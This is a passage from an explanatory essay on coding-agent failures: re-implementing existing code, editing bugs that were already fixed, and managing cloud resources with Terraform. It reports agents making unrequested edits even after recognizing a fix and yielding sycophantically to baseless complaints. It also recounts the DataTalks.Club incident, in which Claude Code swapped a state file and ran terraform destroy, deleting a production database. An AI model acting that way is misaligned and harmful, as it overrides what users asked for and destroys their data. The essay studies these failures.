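The rise from 13.8% to 50.8% looks like a habit that gets worse as the work goes on. But C_dup is cumulative. Once a chain contains a re-implementation, it counts as duplicated for good, even if the agent behaves perfectly from then on. If every turn carried the same 13.8% chance of a re-implementation, the share of duplicated chains after five turns would be

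1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ ≈ 52%

which is slightly more than the observed figure. The same calculation for each combination gives:

| Model and harness | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 5 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, mini-SWE-agent | 14.7% | 60.0% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, mini-SWE-agent | 10.7% | 33.3% | 43% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, mini-SWE-agent | 14.7% | 57.3% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3, mini-SWE-agent | 16.0% | 58.7% | 58% |
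| GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenCode | 10.7% | 52.0% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, OpenCode | 9.3% | 25.3% | 39% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, OpenCode | 21.3% | 69.3% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 13.3% | 50.7% | 51% |

The constant-rate figures are my calculation, not Ma and colleagues', and assume that turns are independent. Four of the eight combinations are within three points of the constant rate. In both harnesses, GPT-5.6 Terra ends above it and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash ends below it. The turn-1 rates are based on few cases (9.3% of 75 chains is seven chains), so any single row is weak evidence.

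The assumption of independence could hide a small increase in the chance of duplication per turn. If duplication is more likely in some chains than in others, a constant chance per turn would produce fewer than 52% duplicated chains, and the observed 50.8% would then mean that the chance had risen slightly. After turn 1, agents also have more functions to duplicate, because they can copy their own. Duplicates still accumulate. If an agent re-implements something in about one turn in seven and nobody cleans up, half of all projects will contain duplicates after five turns.

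### What agents know about their earlier work

Ma and colleagues also varied the note that describes the agent's earlier functions. They ran all 75 chains three times with Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, once with no note, once with the usual list of interfaces, and once with the complete source code of every earlier file pasted into the requirement. The earlier files stayed in the library in all three cases.

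| Note | Own functions reused | Library targets read | Duplicated chains at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% |

Pass rates were almost the same in each case, between 70% and 72%.

The full source contains everything in the list of interfaces and more, yet it helped no more than having no note. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents benefit from a compact map of what exists, not from more information. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the notes were worded differently. The interface note included a sentence saying the agent was "encouraged to reuse" the functions, and the source note didn't. All three versions included the general instruction to reuse existing modules, but only the interface note applied it to these functions. Full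 source code wasn't tested with the same sentence, so one can't tell how much of the 39-point gap comes from the format and how much from the encouragement.

Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to how inclined the agent is to build on existing code, rather than to its access to information. If a single sentence can more than double reuse, that inclination is easy to change, at least for this model.

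As a side effect, the interface note led the agent to open fewer files, 13.5 per turn compared with 27.7 without the note. It therefore read fewer library functions and reused 50.5% of the library targets instead of 58.9%. The agent seems to have treated the note as a complete survey of the existing code, although it covered only the agent's own code. The note still increased reuse overall. A typical later turn had 1.9 library targets and 2.4 of the agent's own, so the reuse rates work out to roughly 2.6 reused functions per turn with the note and 1.8 without it. Project instruction files, which a later section covers, could have the same side effect.

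This experiment is also the study's best evidence that duplication can speed up. The three settings are identical in turn 1, when there is no earlier work to describe, and their average duplication rate in that turn was 20.4%. At a constant rate, that would grow to 68% by turn 5, which is almost exactly what happened with the list of interfaces. The figure reached 89.3% with no note and 94.7% with the full source. In those two settings, the agent reused only three in ten of its own functions, and it had more of them to duplicate each turn.

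### Agents that extend their own programs

In RepoReuse the agent adds new files to somebody else's library. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent in an empty folder and has it keep extending its own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. One problem asks for a program that searches source code, starting with exact text and simple patterns in Python files. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, a later one adds searches by code structure, and the last adds three more languages. The specification describes only how the program should behave when run, so the agent decides how to organize the code. Each checkpoint begins a new session with the previous files and no record of the earlier conversation.

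Orlanski and colleagues score the code in two ways besides testing it. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either repetitive or wasteful:

verbosity = |wasteful lines ∪ cloned lines| / |all lines|

A line is wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once, and cloned if it repeats the structure of code elsewhere in the program. The other score, erosion, measures how much of the program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. Each function f gets a mass

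mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where SLOC is its number of lines and CC its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a CC above 10. For example, a program with one 100-line function of complexity 12 (mass 120) and four 25-line functions of complexity 3 (mass 15 each) has an erosion of 120/180, or 67%.

Across the fifteen models tested, verbosity scores rose in 75.5% of runs and erosion scores in 77%. Nearly all of the increase in verbosity came from duplication. Cloned code grew by 96% between the first checkpoint and the last, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3%. The programs were also often wrong, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints.

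*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a post about an earlier version of the benchmark, traces one duplicated function. Claude Opus 4.5 was writing an electronic circuit simulator. At checkpoint 3, it wrote `parse_literal`, a 65-line function that reads numbers. Checkpoint 4 required the program to accept an unknown value, X, alongside 0 and 1, and the agent wrote `parse_3val_literal`, a 75-line function with the same structure and error messages. Adding an option to the original function would have saved more than 60 lines. The agent added over 4,500 lines in later checkpoints and never merged the two functions.

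The match is so close that the agent had almost certainly read the original, which makes this another case of finding code and not using it. Copying may even have been safer in the short run, because changing `parse_literal` could have broken features that already worked, and the tests at each checkpoint include all the tests from earlier ones.

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub to see whether people do any better. Average verbosity was 0.19 in these projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs, and average erosion was 0.34 against 0.68. Verbosity also rose about seven times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but this is less informative than the difference in averages because the steps differ. An agent's step is a checkpoint, which adds a whole feature to a small program and typically changes 30% or more of its lines. In the human projects, which have up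 to two million lines, a step is the gap between two sampled commits (saved sets of changes). The percentages should move more slowly there, whoever wrote the code.

The researchers also tried two prompts on three GPT models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The list lowered verbosity by 28% to 36%, but in most cases quality started higher and still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint. The two prompts raised costs by 12% on average, and with the list, the share of checkpoints that GPT-5.5 passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. General advice helped less here than the interface note did in RepoReuse. This slightly supports Ma and colleagues' view that naming specific functions helps, but the two studies measure things too different to settle the question.

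### Duplication in real projects

Benchmarks leave out the people who review an agent's code and tidy up after it. Huang and colleagues looked for duplication in actual pull requests, the proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. They took 617 from crewAI, an open-source Python project that receives many contributions from agents. For each one they used a model to convert every function into a vector v, a list of numbers that represents what the code does, so that functions with similar purposes get similar vectors. They then scored the pull request by its closest match to existing code:

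MRS = max over new functions f, max over existing functions g, of cos(v(f), v(g))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Taking the maximum means that one bad duplicate is enough for a high score. The method can in principle catch Type-4 clones, and it leaves out functions that a developer had only moved or renamed.

Agents' pull requests scored 0.287 on average, and human ones 0.153. Huang and colleagues interpret this as agents disregarding chances to reuse code. The direction agrees with the benchmarks, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Both averages are low for a best match against every function in a large project, so many pull requests probably scored close to zero, perhaps because they added no functions. If so, part of the gap may only mean that agents add functions more often. Pull requests that add more functions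 also have more chances at a high score. The comparison also covers only one project, crewAI.

Reviewers may not be catching these duplicates. In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, Huang and colleagues found that review comments on agents' work were more neutral or positive in tone than comments on people's work, though tone is weak evidence of whether anyone checked for existing code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes stronger evidence from Khelifi and colleagues. In their study, the median pull request received no comments on specific lines of code, whether it came from an agent or a person.

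Larger studies have found little or no increase in duplication. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared 518 open-source projects, before and after their first pull requests from agents, with similar projects that had not adopted agents. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7.9% in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools and fell by 0.9% in projects that already used AI code editors. Neither change was statistically significant. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used the same method on projects that adopted the Cursor editor and found a rise of 7.0%, which was also not significant. Code complexity, however, rose by 35% to 43% in these comparisons.

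The two estimates near 7% are not significant, but given their standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a 2% fall to a 17% rise. These are relative changes, so even a 17% rise would take a project from 5% duplicated lines to just under 6%.

In *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026) compared 50 long-running projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026. They chose projects that showed traces of agent use by 2026. The median share of duplicated lines in the Java projects was 6.4% in 2021 and 6.35% in 2026. In the Python projects, it rose from 3.35% to 3.55%.

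*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that about 13% of AI-generated code duplicated other files, compared with 27% of human code. The study matched code that developers had labeled as AI-generated in their comments with older human code from the same projects. However, much of the AI code came from ChatGPT, and a developer who pastes in a chatbot's answer has usually decided what the project needs before asking. In those cases, it was up to the developer, not the model, to check what already existed.

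All four studies measured duplication with tools that look for repeated stretches of nearly identical code. Such tools would find `parse_3val_literal` but could easily miss the second version of the seaborn function. The studies' results are good evidence that agents have not filled open-source projects with pasted code, but weak evidence about Type-4 clones. Averages over a whole project also change slowly, because agents wrote only part of the code in a project that is many years old. Marchezan and colleagues also compared functions by meaning and found no significant increase, but they tested the median similarity of pairs of functions in each project, which would hardly move if an agent had duplicated one function in fifty.

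People also duplicate code, and not always by mistake. In a 2021 version of doccano, a tool for labeling text, Marchezan and colleagues found nearly the same deletion function in two files, one for labels and one for comments. In a 2026 version of a Microsoft sample project, they found two nearly identical functions that look up a workspace's ID, one in the main code and one in the tests. They couldn't tell why both existed. A test with its own copy of a function can catch a bug in the original that a test calling the original might miss, so reusing an existing function is sometimes the wrong choice for an agent.

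## Changing code that needs no change

Sometimes an agent overlooks that a bug has already been fixed. Suppose the weather service's rate limiter wrongly refuses requests from the nightly billing job. An engineer repairs `throttle.py` on Tuesday, but nobody closes the bug report, and on Friday an automated system hands it to an agent. The agent should submit an empty patch (a patch is the set of changes an agent submits) and say that the bug is gone. But it might instead add a second exemption for the billing job, or rewrite the lines that the engineer just repaired.

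Agents often work on bugs that somebody else has fixed. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) studied 8,106 bug-fix pull requests from five coding agents, of which maintainers had closed 2,113 without accepting them. In a random sample of 326 of these rejected pull requests, 22.1% failed because another pull request had resolved the issue, and 8.0% because the issue had become obsolete or unimportant. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives a similar figure, with 142 of 600 rejected pull requests duplicating an existing one. If the sample of 326 is typical, about 6% of all the agents' bug-fix pull requests were rejected because another had resolved the issue. But some of those other fixes arrived while the agent's pull request was waiting for review, so checking at the start would not have found them.

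### How FixedBench works

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that measures how agents respond to reports of bugs that have already been fixed. It uses 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the human developers' fix applied before the agent starts. The agent then receives the original bug report.

The agent abstains correctly if its patch changes no lines other than comments, documentation and tests. It can therefore add a test for the old bug without failing. Any other edit counts as a failure, even if it only renames a variable. A script that the agent wrote to reproduce the bug and left behind could also count as a failure, unless its name marks it as a test.

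In the best-case setting, the agent has all the software it needs to run the code, along with the project's Git history, where the latest commit is the fix. One command to show that commit would reveal that somebody had already done the work. In the worst-case setting, the agent has no history and has to install the software before it can run the code.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. Even in the best case, the models made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of runs. In the worst case, abstention fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers added to the best case a correct test for the reported bug, which the agent could run and see pass, abstention rose to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, so more than a quarter of runs still ended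 in an unwanted edit.

### Telling the agent that it can leave the code alone

All these results come from giving the agent the bug report and nothing else. Gloaguen and colleagues also tried three prompts with additional instructions. In the best case, the two models abstained at these rates:

| Prompt | Instructions added to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
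| Edit | Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or Fix | Reproduce the bug, then fix it only if it is still there | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Adding an instruction to leave the code alone if the bug was gone (Abstain or Fix) produced large, statistically significant improvements in both. In the worst case, abstention rose to 72.9% for Sonnet 4.6 and 85.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. The added instruction didn't make the agents worse at fixing real bugs. On the original code, Sonnet 4.6 fixed 72.0% of the bugs with the plain report and 72.5% with Abstain or Fix.

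Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents hold back only when inaction is presented as a way to succeed. The wording of the prompts supports a narrower conclusion. The Abstain or Fix prompt doesn't mention success but gives a direct order for this situation: "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes". The Reproduce prompt continues "Then fix the issue", with no condition attached, so an agent that follows it literally has to change something. The experiment shows that agents handle stale reports much better when told how. Testing whether permission alone is enough would require a weaker sentence, such as "an empty patch can be a correct answer".

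More reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 61.5% of runs at the lowest effort setting and 65.8% at the highest, which Gloaguen and colleagues report as no significant effect. With only four effort levels, their test could not have found one. Abstention rose with each step up in effort, but 2 of the 24 possible orderings are a perfect rise or fall, so chance alone would produce one 8% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The size of the gain is more informative. In the main experiment, the same model abstained in 60.5% of runs at the highest effort, so two measurements at the same setting differed by more than the gain from extra reasoning.

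### Agents that never checked and agents that saw the fix

An agent that edits fixed code may not know about the fix, or it may know and edit anyway. To separate the two, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the behavior in Sonnet 4.6's trajectories. With the plain bug report in the best case, 130 runs ended in abstention and 70 in an unwanted edit:

| Behavior | Runs that abstained | Runs that edited |
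|---|---|---|
| Checked the Git history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Stated that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

These percentages mean that in 52 of the 70 runs with unwanted edits, the agent never stated that the bug was fixed. In at least 27, it neither looked at the history nor tried to reproduce the bug. In the other 18 runs, it recognized that the bug was fixed but changed the code anyway.

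With the Reproduce prompt, Sonnet 4.6 stated that the bug was fixed in 79.5% of runs, up from 68.0%, but abstained in only 65.5%. It had therefore recognized the fix before making at least 28 of its 69 unwanted edits. Checking more often mostly meant that the agent knew the bug was fixed when it edited the code anyway. With the Abstain or Fix prompt, it recognized the fix about as often (81.0%) but abstained in 80.5% of runs. The numbers are approximate because GPT-5.4's labels had a precision of 80.5% and a recall of 75.0% against human labels on 50 trajectories.

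In 87.1% of the runs with unwanted edits, the agent fixed a problem similar to the reported one. Some of these problems may have been real bugs that a maintainer might want fixed, though probably not as part of a closed issue. Others were not real bugs. ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich research group behind FixedBench, describes a run in which the model GLM-5 found the commit that had fixed the reported bug. It then changed unrelated code to fix a bug that did not exist, without testing whether the change did anything.

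### Bugs that are only partly fixed

Suppose that Tuesday's repair to `throttle.py` exempts the nightly billing job but not the monthly one. The report is now partly stale, and an agent that sees a recent commit about billing might stop there. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt some SWE-bench Verified tasks. They kept 150 attempts that failed the tests and left each one in the code for the next agent to find. Here the agent should edit, so abstaining is the mistake:

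| Model and prompt | Abstained, bug fully fixed | Abstained, fix incomplete or wrong | Repaired the incomplete or wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Issue | 65.0% | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Abstain or Fix | 80.5% | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Issue | 60.5% | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Abstain or Fix | 88.5% | 93.6% | 2.9% |

In every row, the agents left broken code alone at least as often as they left working code alone. The two sets of tasks aren't equally hard, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the agents could tell a good fix from a bad one. The better prompt made them less willing to edit in both cases, without helping them tell the two apart. They can distinguish a fixed bug from one that nobody has touched, since an agent that fixes 72.5% of untouched bugs must edit the code at least that often. Partial fixes probably mislead the agents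 because a bad fix often handles the one example in the bug report, so an agent that tries to reproduce the bug with that example can't.

The better prompt reduced repairs by less than the abstention rates suggest. With it, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly abstained 10.6 points more often but repaired only 2.7 points fewer bugs, a drop within the margin of error. Most of the edits it no longer made would have failed anyway. On fully fixed bugs, the prompt prevented 15.5 unwanted edits per 100 runs. If stale and partly fixed reports were equally common, it would therefore prevent about six unwanted edits for every repair lost. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm it does to wrongly declare a bug fixed. An agent that does this with the monthly job may get the report closed, whereas a failed repair at least leaves it open.

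Wrong abstentions may also be less common than they look, because a fix counts as wrong if it fails SWE-bench Verified's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models could not reliably solve. In 35.5% of them, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct solutions. The 150 partly fixed tasks probably include many such cases, because strong models do badly on them too. Sonnet 4.6, for example, solved only 27.3% of them starting from the original code. Some of the GPT-5 nano fixes that were counted as wrong may therefore have been correct, in which case the agents were right to leave them alone.

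### Reducing one error without increasing the other

An agent that never edits anything would get a perfect score on FixedBench's main test. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by scoring tasks in pairs. It has 263 pairs, all set in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, which has a single flaw, such as contradictory instructions. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, and the best of 17 models did so for 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the flawed ones. The gap isn't inevitable, because Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly better at holding back than at acting.

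Some of the flaws became visible only when the agent used its tools. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the flaw had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent went ahead anyway. The comparable figure in FixedBench is about a quarter, but it counts only agents that explicitly stated that the bug was fixed, and an agent can have the evidence in its history without drawing that conclusion.

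*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) describes a way to improve the trade-off between the two errors in a slightly different situation, where the agent has written working code and a simulated user complains that it is wrong without naming a case that fails. Four Gemini models made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of such complaints. Bui then had the agent write a private list of its main claims about the code before reading each reply, with the checks behind each claim and its confidence in it. The rate of unnecessary edits fell to between 23% and 50%.

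Telling the agent to stand firm caused the opposite error. One model given such instructions left its code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. With the list, it attempted a fix for all of them, though there were only 11. In a separate test on written reports and calculations, a list made after reading the complaint gave less than a quarter of the benefit of one made before.

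This doesn't apply directly to stale bug reports, because a FixedBench agent has no earlier work to list. A harness could perhaps have the agent run the project's tests and record what works before it sees the bug report, but Bui did not test that.

### Where the bias might come from

Gloaguen and colleagues found what they call an action bias, a tendency to make a change even when none is needed. They write that it "likely stems from" reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Nearly all the coding tasks in this stage require a change, so a model never earns a reward for an empty patch. ETH SRI gives the same explanation without the "likely".

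This explanation is an inference, because the researchers trained no models and did not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning. A direct test would train two copies of a model, include some already-fixed bugs in the training tasks of only one, and run both on FixedBench. Research on rewarding exploration, covered in a later section, comes closer to such a test. The large effect of the prompts fits this explanation but also fits others.

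Alternatively, the agent may be trusting the user's report that a bug exists. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves compare the agents' behavior to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. ETH SRI found that abstention correlated more closely with a model's score on BullshitBench, which tests whether models push back on nonsensical requests, than with its coding ability. Bui's agents also gave in to complaints that came with no evidence. Reinforcement learning may well cause sycophancy too, so both accounts could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Adding tasks with empty answers should help if the problem is a shortage of them, whereas a model that defers to users needs to learn to check what they tell it, not only when they report bugs that are already fixed.

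A simple urge to edit also wouldn't easily explain why the agents mostly left the partly fixed bugs alone. Agents don't greatly over-edit when a bug is real, either. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took successful patches from 18 newer models, undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the agents' blocks could be undone without failing the tests, compared with about 14% of the blocks in human developers' patches. On a stricter check, which also compared the program's behavior on inputs that the tests don't cover, the agents did somewhat worse than the developers. On either measure, the excess is small compared with FixedBench, where all the code that agents changed was unneeded. The agents' main difficulty seems to be deciding whether to change anything.

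### Tasks that models may have seen before

OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix or specific details of the problem for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that FixedBench "completely sidesteps" this memorization problem, because remembering a patch doesn't help a model when the correct answer is to leave the code unchanged.

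That is too strong, because memory could either raise or lower abstention. A model that remembers the fix could recognize it in the code and conclude that the work is done. But it might also recognize the task as a SWE-bench problem, where an empty patch always fails, and edit the code for that reason.

ETH SRI describes a separate experiment with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer, less familiar projects. Agents abstained less often in this experiment. GLM-5 and the Claude models abstained about half the time, and most of the others less than 30%. This would be expected if memory had been helping the agents recognize fixes, although the experiments may have differed in other ways. The effect of the instructions was more consistent across the experiments than the absolute rates were. GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 24% of runs with the plain report, 30% when told to reproduce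 the bug first, and 77% when told to leave the code alone if the bug was gone.

The models tested in FixedBench are also no longer the newest. Bui's experiments included Gemini 4.0 Argon, which still made unnecessary edits after 57.9% of mistaken complaints. That rate was 22.9% when the model had written down its checks beforehand.

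## Creating and deleting cloud resources without an inventory

An agent's command to create or delete a cloud server takes effect right away, whereas its patch for a bug that is already gone usually waits for someone to review it. Cloud accounts are also harder to survey than code. A repository's files sit in one folder that an agent can search, but a cloud has no central record of everything a customer runs, according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). Each service can be queried only about its own resources.

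Many teams therefore keep their own record through infrastructure as code. They write text files describing the servers, databases and networks they want, and a tool creates those resources. The most common tool is HashiCorp's Terraform.

### Configuration, state and real resources

Terraform works with three things:

- The configuration is the set of text files that describe the resources the team wants. Each resource has an address, such as `aws_instance.web`.
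- The state file lists the resources that Terraform manages. It links each address to the ID of a real object, such as `i-abcd1234`.
- The real resources exist in the cloud account whether or not any file mentions them.

Terraform needs the state file because a configuration describes a server but doesn't identify which existing server it refers to. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes had no state file and recognized resources by their tags (labels attached to them), which failed because some resources can't have tags. By default, Terraform saves the state file in the folder where somebody runs it, so the file stays on that person's computer unless the team sets up shared storage.

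The command `terraform plan` previews changes without making them. As HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes, it first looks up the real objects listed in the state to bring their details up to date, then compares the result with the configuration. Let C be the set of addresses in the configuration, and S the set of addresses in the state whose objects still exist. Then

create = C \ S

destroy = S \ C

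check for changed settings = C ∩ S

where C \ S means everything in C that is not in S. In HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state*, a tutorial, the reader moves a running server's entry into a state file whose configuration doesn't mention that server, and the next plan proposes to destroy it. Later the reader deletes a different server through Amazon's own tools, and the next plan proposes to create it again.

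When Terraform makes a plan, it looks up the objects in its state file and does not search the account for others. The plan omits any existing resource that is in neither the state file nor the configuration. If a resource is in the configuration but not the state file, the plan includes creating it, even though it already exists. A configuration can look up an existing resource with a data source, but somebody has to know about the resource to write the lookup.

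Three other commands make changes:

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `terraform apply` | Makes a new plan, asks for confirmation unless told not to, and carries out the plan |
| `terraform import` | Adds an existing object to the state under a given address |
| `terraform destroy` | Deletes every object that the state lists, after asking for confirmation |

HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains that running destroy is equivalent to emptying the configuration and running apply. Terraform then deletes every resource listed in the folder's state file. In the tutorial, the reader moves a server's entry out of one folder's state file and then runs destroy in that folder. The command deletes nothing, and the server keeps running.

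### Five resources and an empty state file

Suppose the weather service from the earlier example runs on four servers and a database named `weather-db`. Three of the servers handle customer requests, and the fourth runs the nightly billing job. An engineer created all five resources with Terraform, and the state file is on the engineer's laptop. An agent on another computer has a copy of the configuration but no state file, and it runs `terraform plan`.

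C contains five addresses and S is empty, so the plan ends with "5 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", with no warning that all five resources already exist. An agent that treats this plan as a survey of the account makes the closed-world assumption that anything missing from the state file is also missing from the account.

If the agent now runs apply, the result depends on each service's rules about names. The database request fails, since *CreateDBInstance*, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation for creating a database, lists an error for a customer who already has a database with the same identifier. The server requests succeed because AWS gives each new server its own ID and can't treat a second identical server as a mistake, as customers often want several. The account now has nine resources, but the new state file lists only the four duplicate servers.

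The failed request is the agent's best clue that something is wrong, and a careful agent would stop there and check what the account already contains. If the agent instead renamed the database `weather-db-2` and tried again, the new servers would have an empty database. And if the second billing server connects to the original `weather-db`, customers could get two invoices.

AWS offers some protection against accidental repeats. *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* warns that a program that retries a request after a timeout may create more resources than intended. Barr, AWS's chief evangelist, describes the remedy for servers on the company's news blog. The program attaches a unique token to the request, and AWS ignores any later request with the same token. This helps when a program sends one request twice, but not here, because the agent's apply is a new request with a new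 token.

The agent then has to clean up, and `terraform destroy` could do three different things:

| State file in the folder | What destroy deletes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | All nine resources |
| The one that the agent's apply wrote | The four duplicates | The five originals |
| The one from the engineer's laptop | The five originals | The four duplicates |

The agent could have avoided this by getting the laptop's state file before the first plan, or by importing the five resources. Importing requires each resource's ID, which an agent can find with the newer `terraform query` command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform query command*, it searches the cloud for resources that match a query file and can write the configuration needed to import them. The resulting inventory covers only the kinds of resource in the query, so a query for servers would not find `weather-db`.

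### The DataTalks.Club incident

On February 26, 2026, Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file and deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering and machine learning. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, the club's founder, explains how it happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* adds some details.

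Grigorev was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He already managed the course platform with Terraform and wanted the new site to share the platform's private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the projects separate, and he overruled it. If they had been separate, each would have had its own state file, and he would have had no reason to bring the course platform's state file into the new project's folder.

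Grigorev began the deployment at about 10 p.m. on a new computer. He assumed the state file was in shared storage, but it was still on his old computer. Claude ran a plan with an empty state, and Rootly reports that the plan proposed about 100 new resources where Grigorev expected five or six. Claude was running without permission prompts, so it applied the plan immediately. If either of them had asked why the number was so high, Claude would not have created duplicates. Listing the account's databases with one AWS command would also have shown that the platform already existed.

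Grigorev noticed the long list and asked about it. Claude explained that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. Grigorev cancelled the apply, but it had already created some resources.

He then sensibly told Claude to inspect the account through the AWS command line, work out which resources were new, and delete only those. According to Rootly, he also told it to leave production (the live systems people use) alone and to show him the list first. This method doesn't depend on the state file, since each deletion names a particular resource. Neither source mentions any wrong deletion at this stage.

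Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, into an archive. He thought the cleanup was finished and pointed Claude to the archive to compare the old resources with the new ones. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. If Claude had unpacked the archive into a separate folder, it could have made the comparison without changing what the next Terraform command would affect.

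Claude then proposed to finish the cleanup with `terraform destroy`. It reasoned that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than using the AWS command line. That would have been right earlier in the evening, when the state file listed only the duplicates. Grigorev thought it made sense and let the command run. A plan in destroy mode would have listed everything to be deleted, including the production database. Destroy normally shows such a list and waits for confirmation, but in his timeline Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

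Claude itself had replaced the state file, so the information it needed was probably still in its context. The mistake looks more like failing to use something it had seen than failing to look. Grigorev could have stopped the command, but he didn't know that the file had changed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) says that Claude ran the command to clear everything and set it up again correctly, whereas Grigorev's account mentions only the cleanup.

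The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application. It also deleted the automatic backups. Grigorev had not known that deleting the database would delete them too. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS found a backup that he could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. If he had kept a backup outside the database service, he could have recovered without AWS's help.

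Grigorev writes that "this incident was my fault" because he relied too much on the agent to run Terraform and on backups he had never fully tested. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run destroy, because he knows what that does. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection for the database, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

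I think he is right about his own role, but Claude's conduct was mixed too. It gave good advice at the start and explained the empty state correctly when asked. Later it changed the state file, then ran a command whose safety depended on that file. An agent can evidently know how Terraform works and still not apply that knowledge when it matters.

### Drift

Even with the right state file, an agent can be wrong about the infrastructure because of drift, a difference between the infrastructure as recorded or specified and as it actually is. Drift often arises because people change resources outside Terraform. In interviews at a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues heard that engineers do this to fix urgent problems, try out settings quickly, and turn on extra logging while debugging. The drift remains if nobody adds the change to the configuration.

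A Terraform plan can propose to undo changes made outside Terraform, which an agent may not expect. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* gives the example of a server whose tag somebody changes by hand from "v1" to "v2". The configuration still contains "v1", so the next plan proposes to change the tag back.

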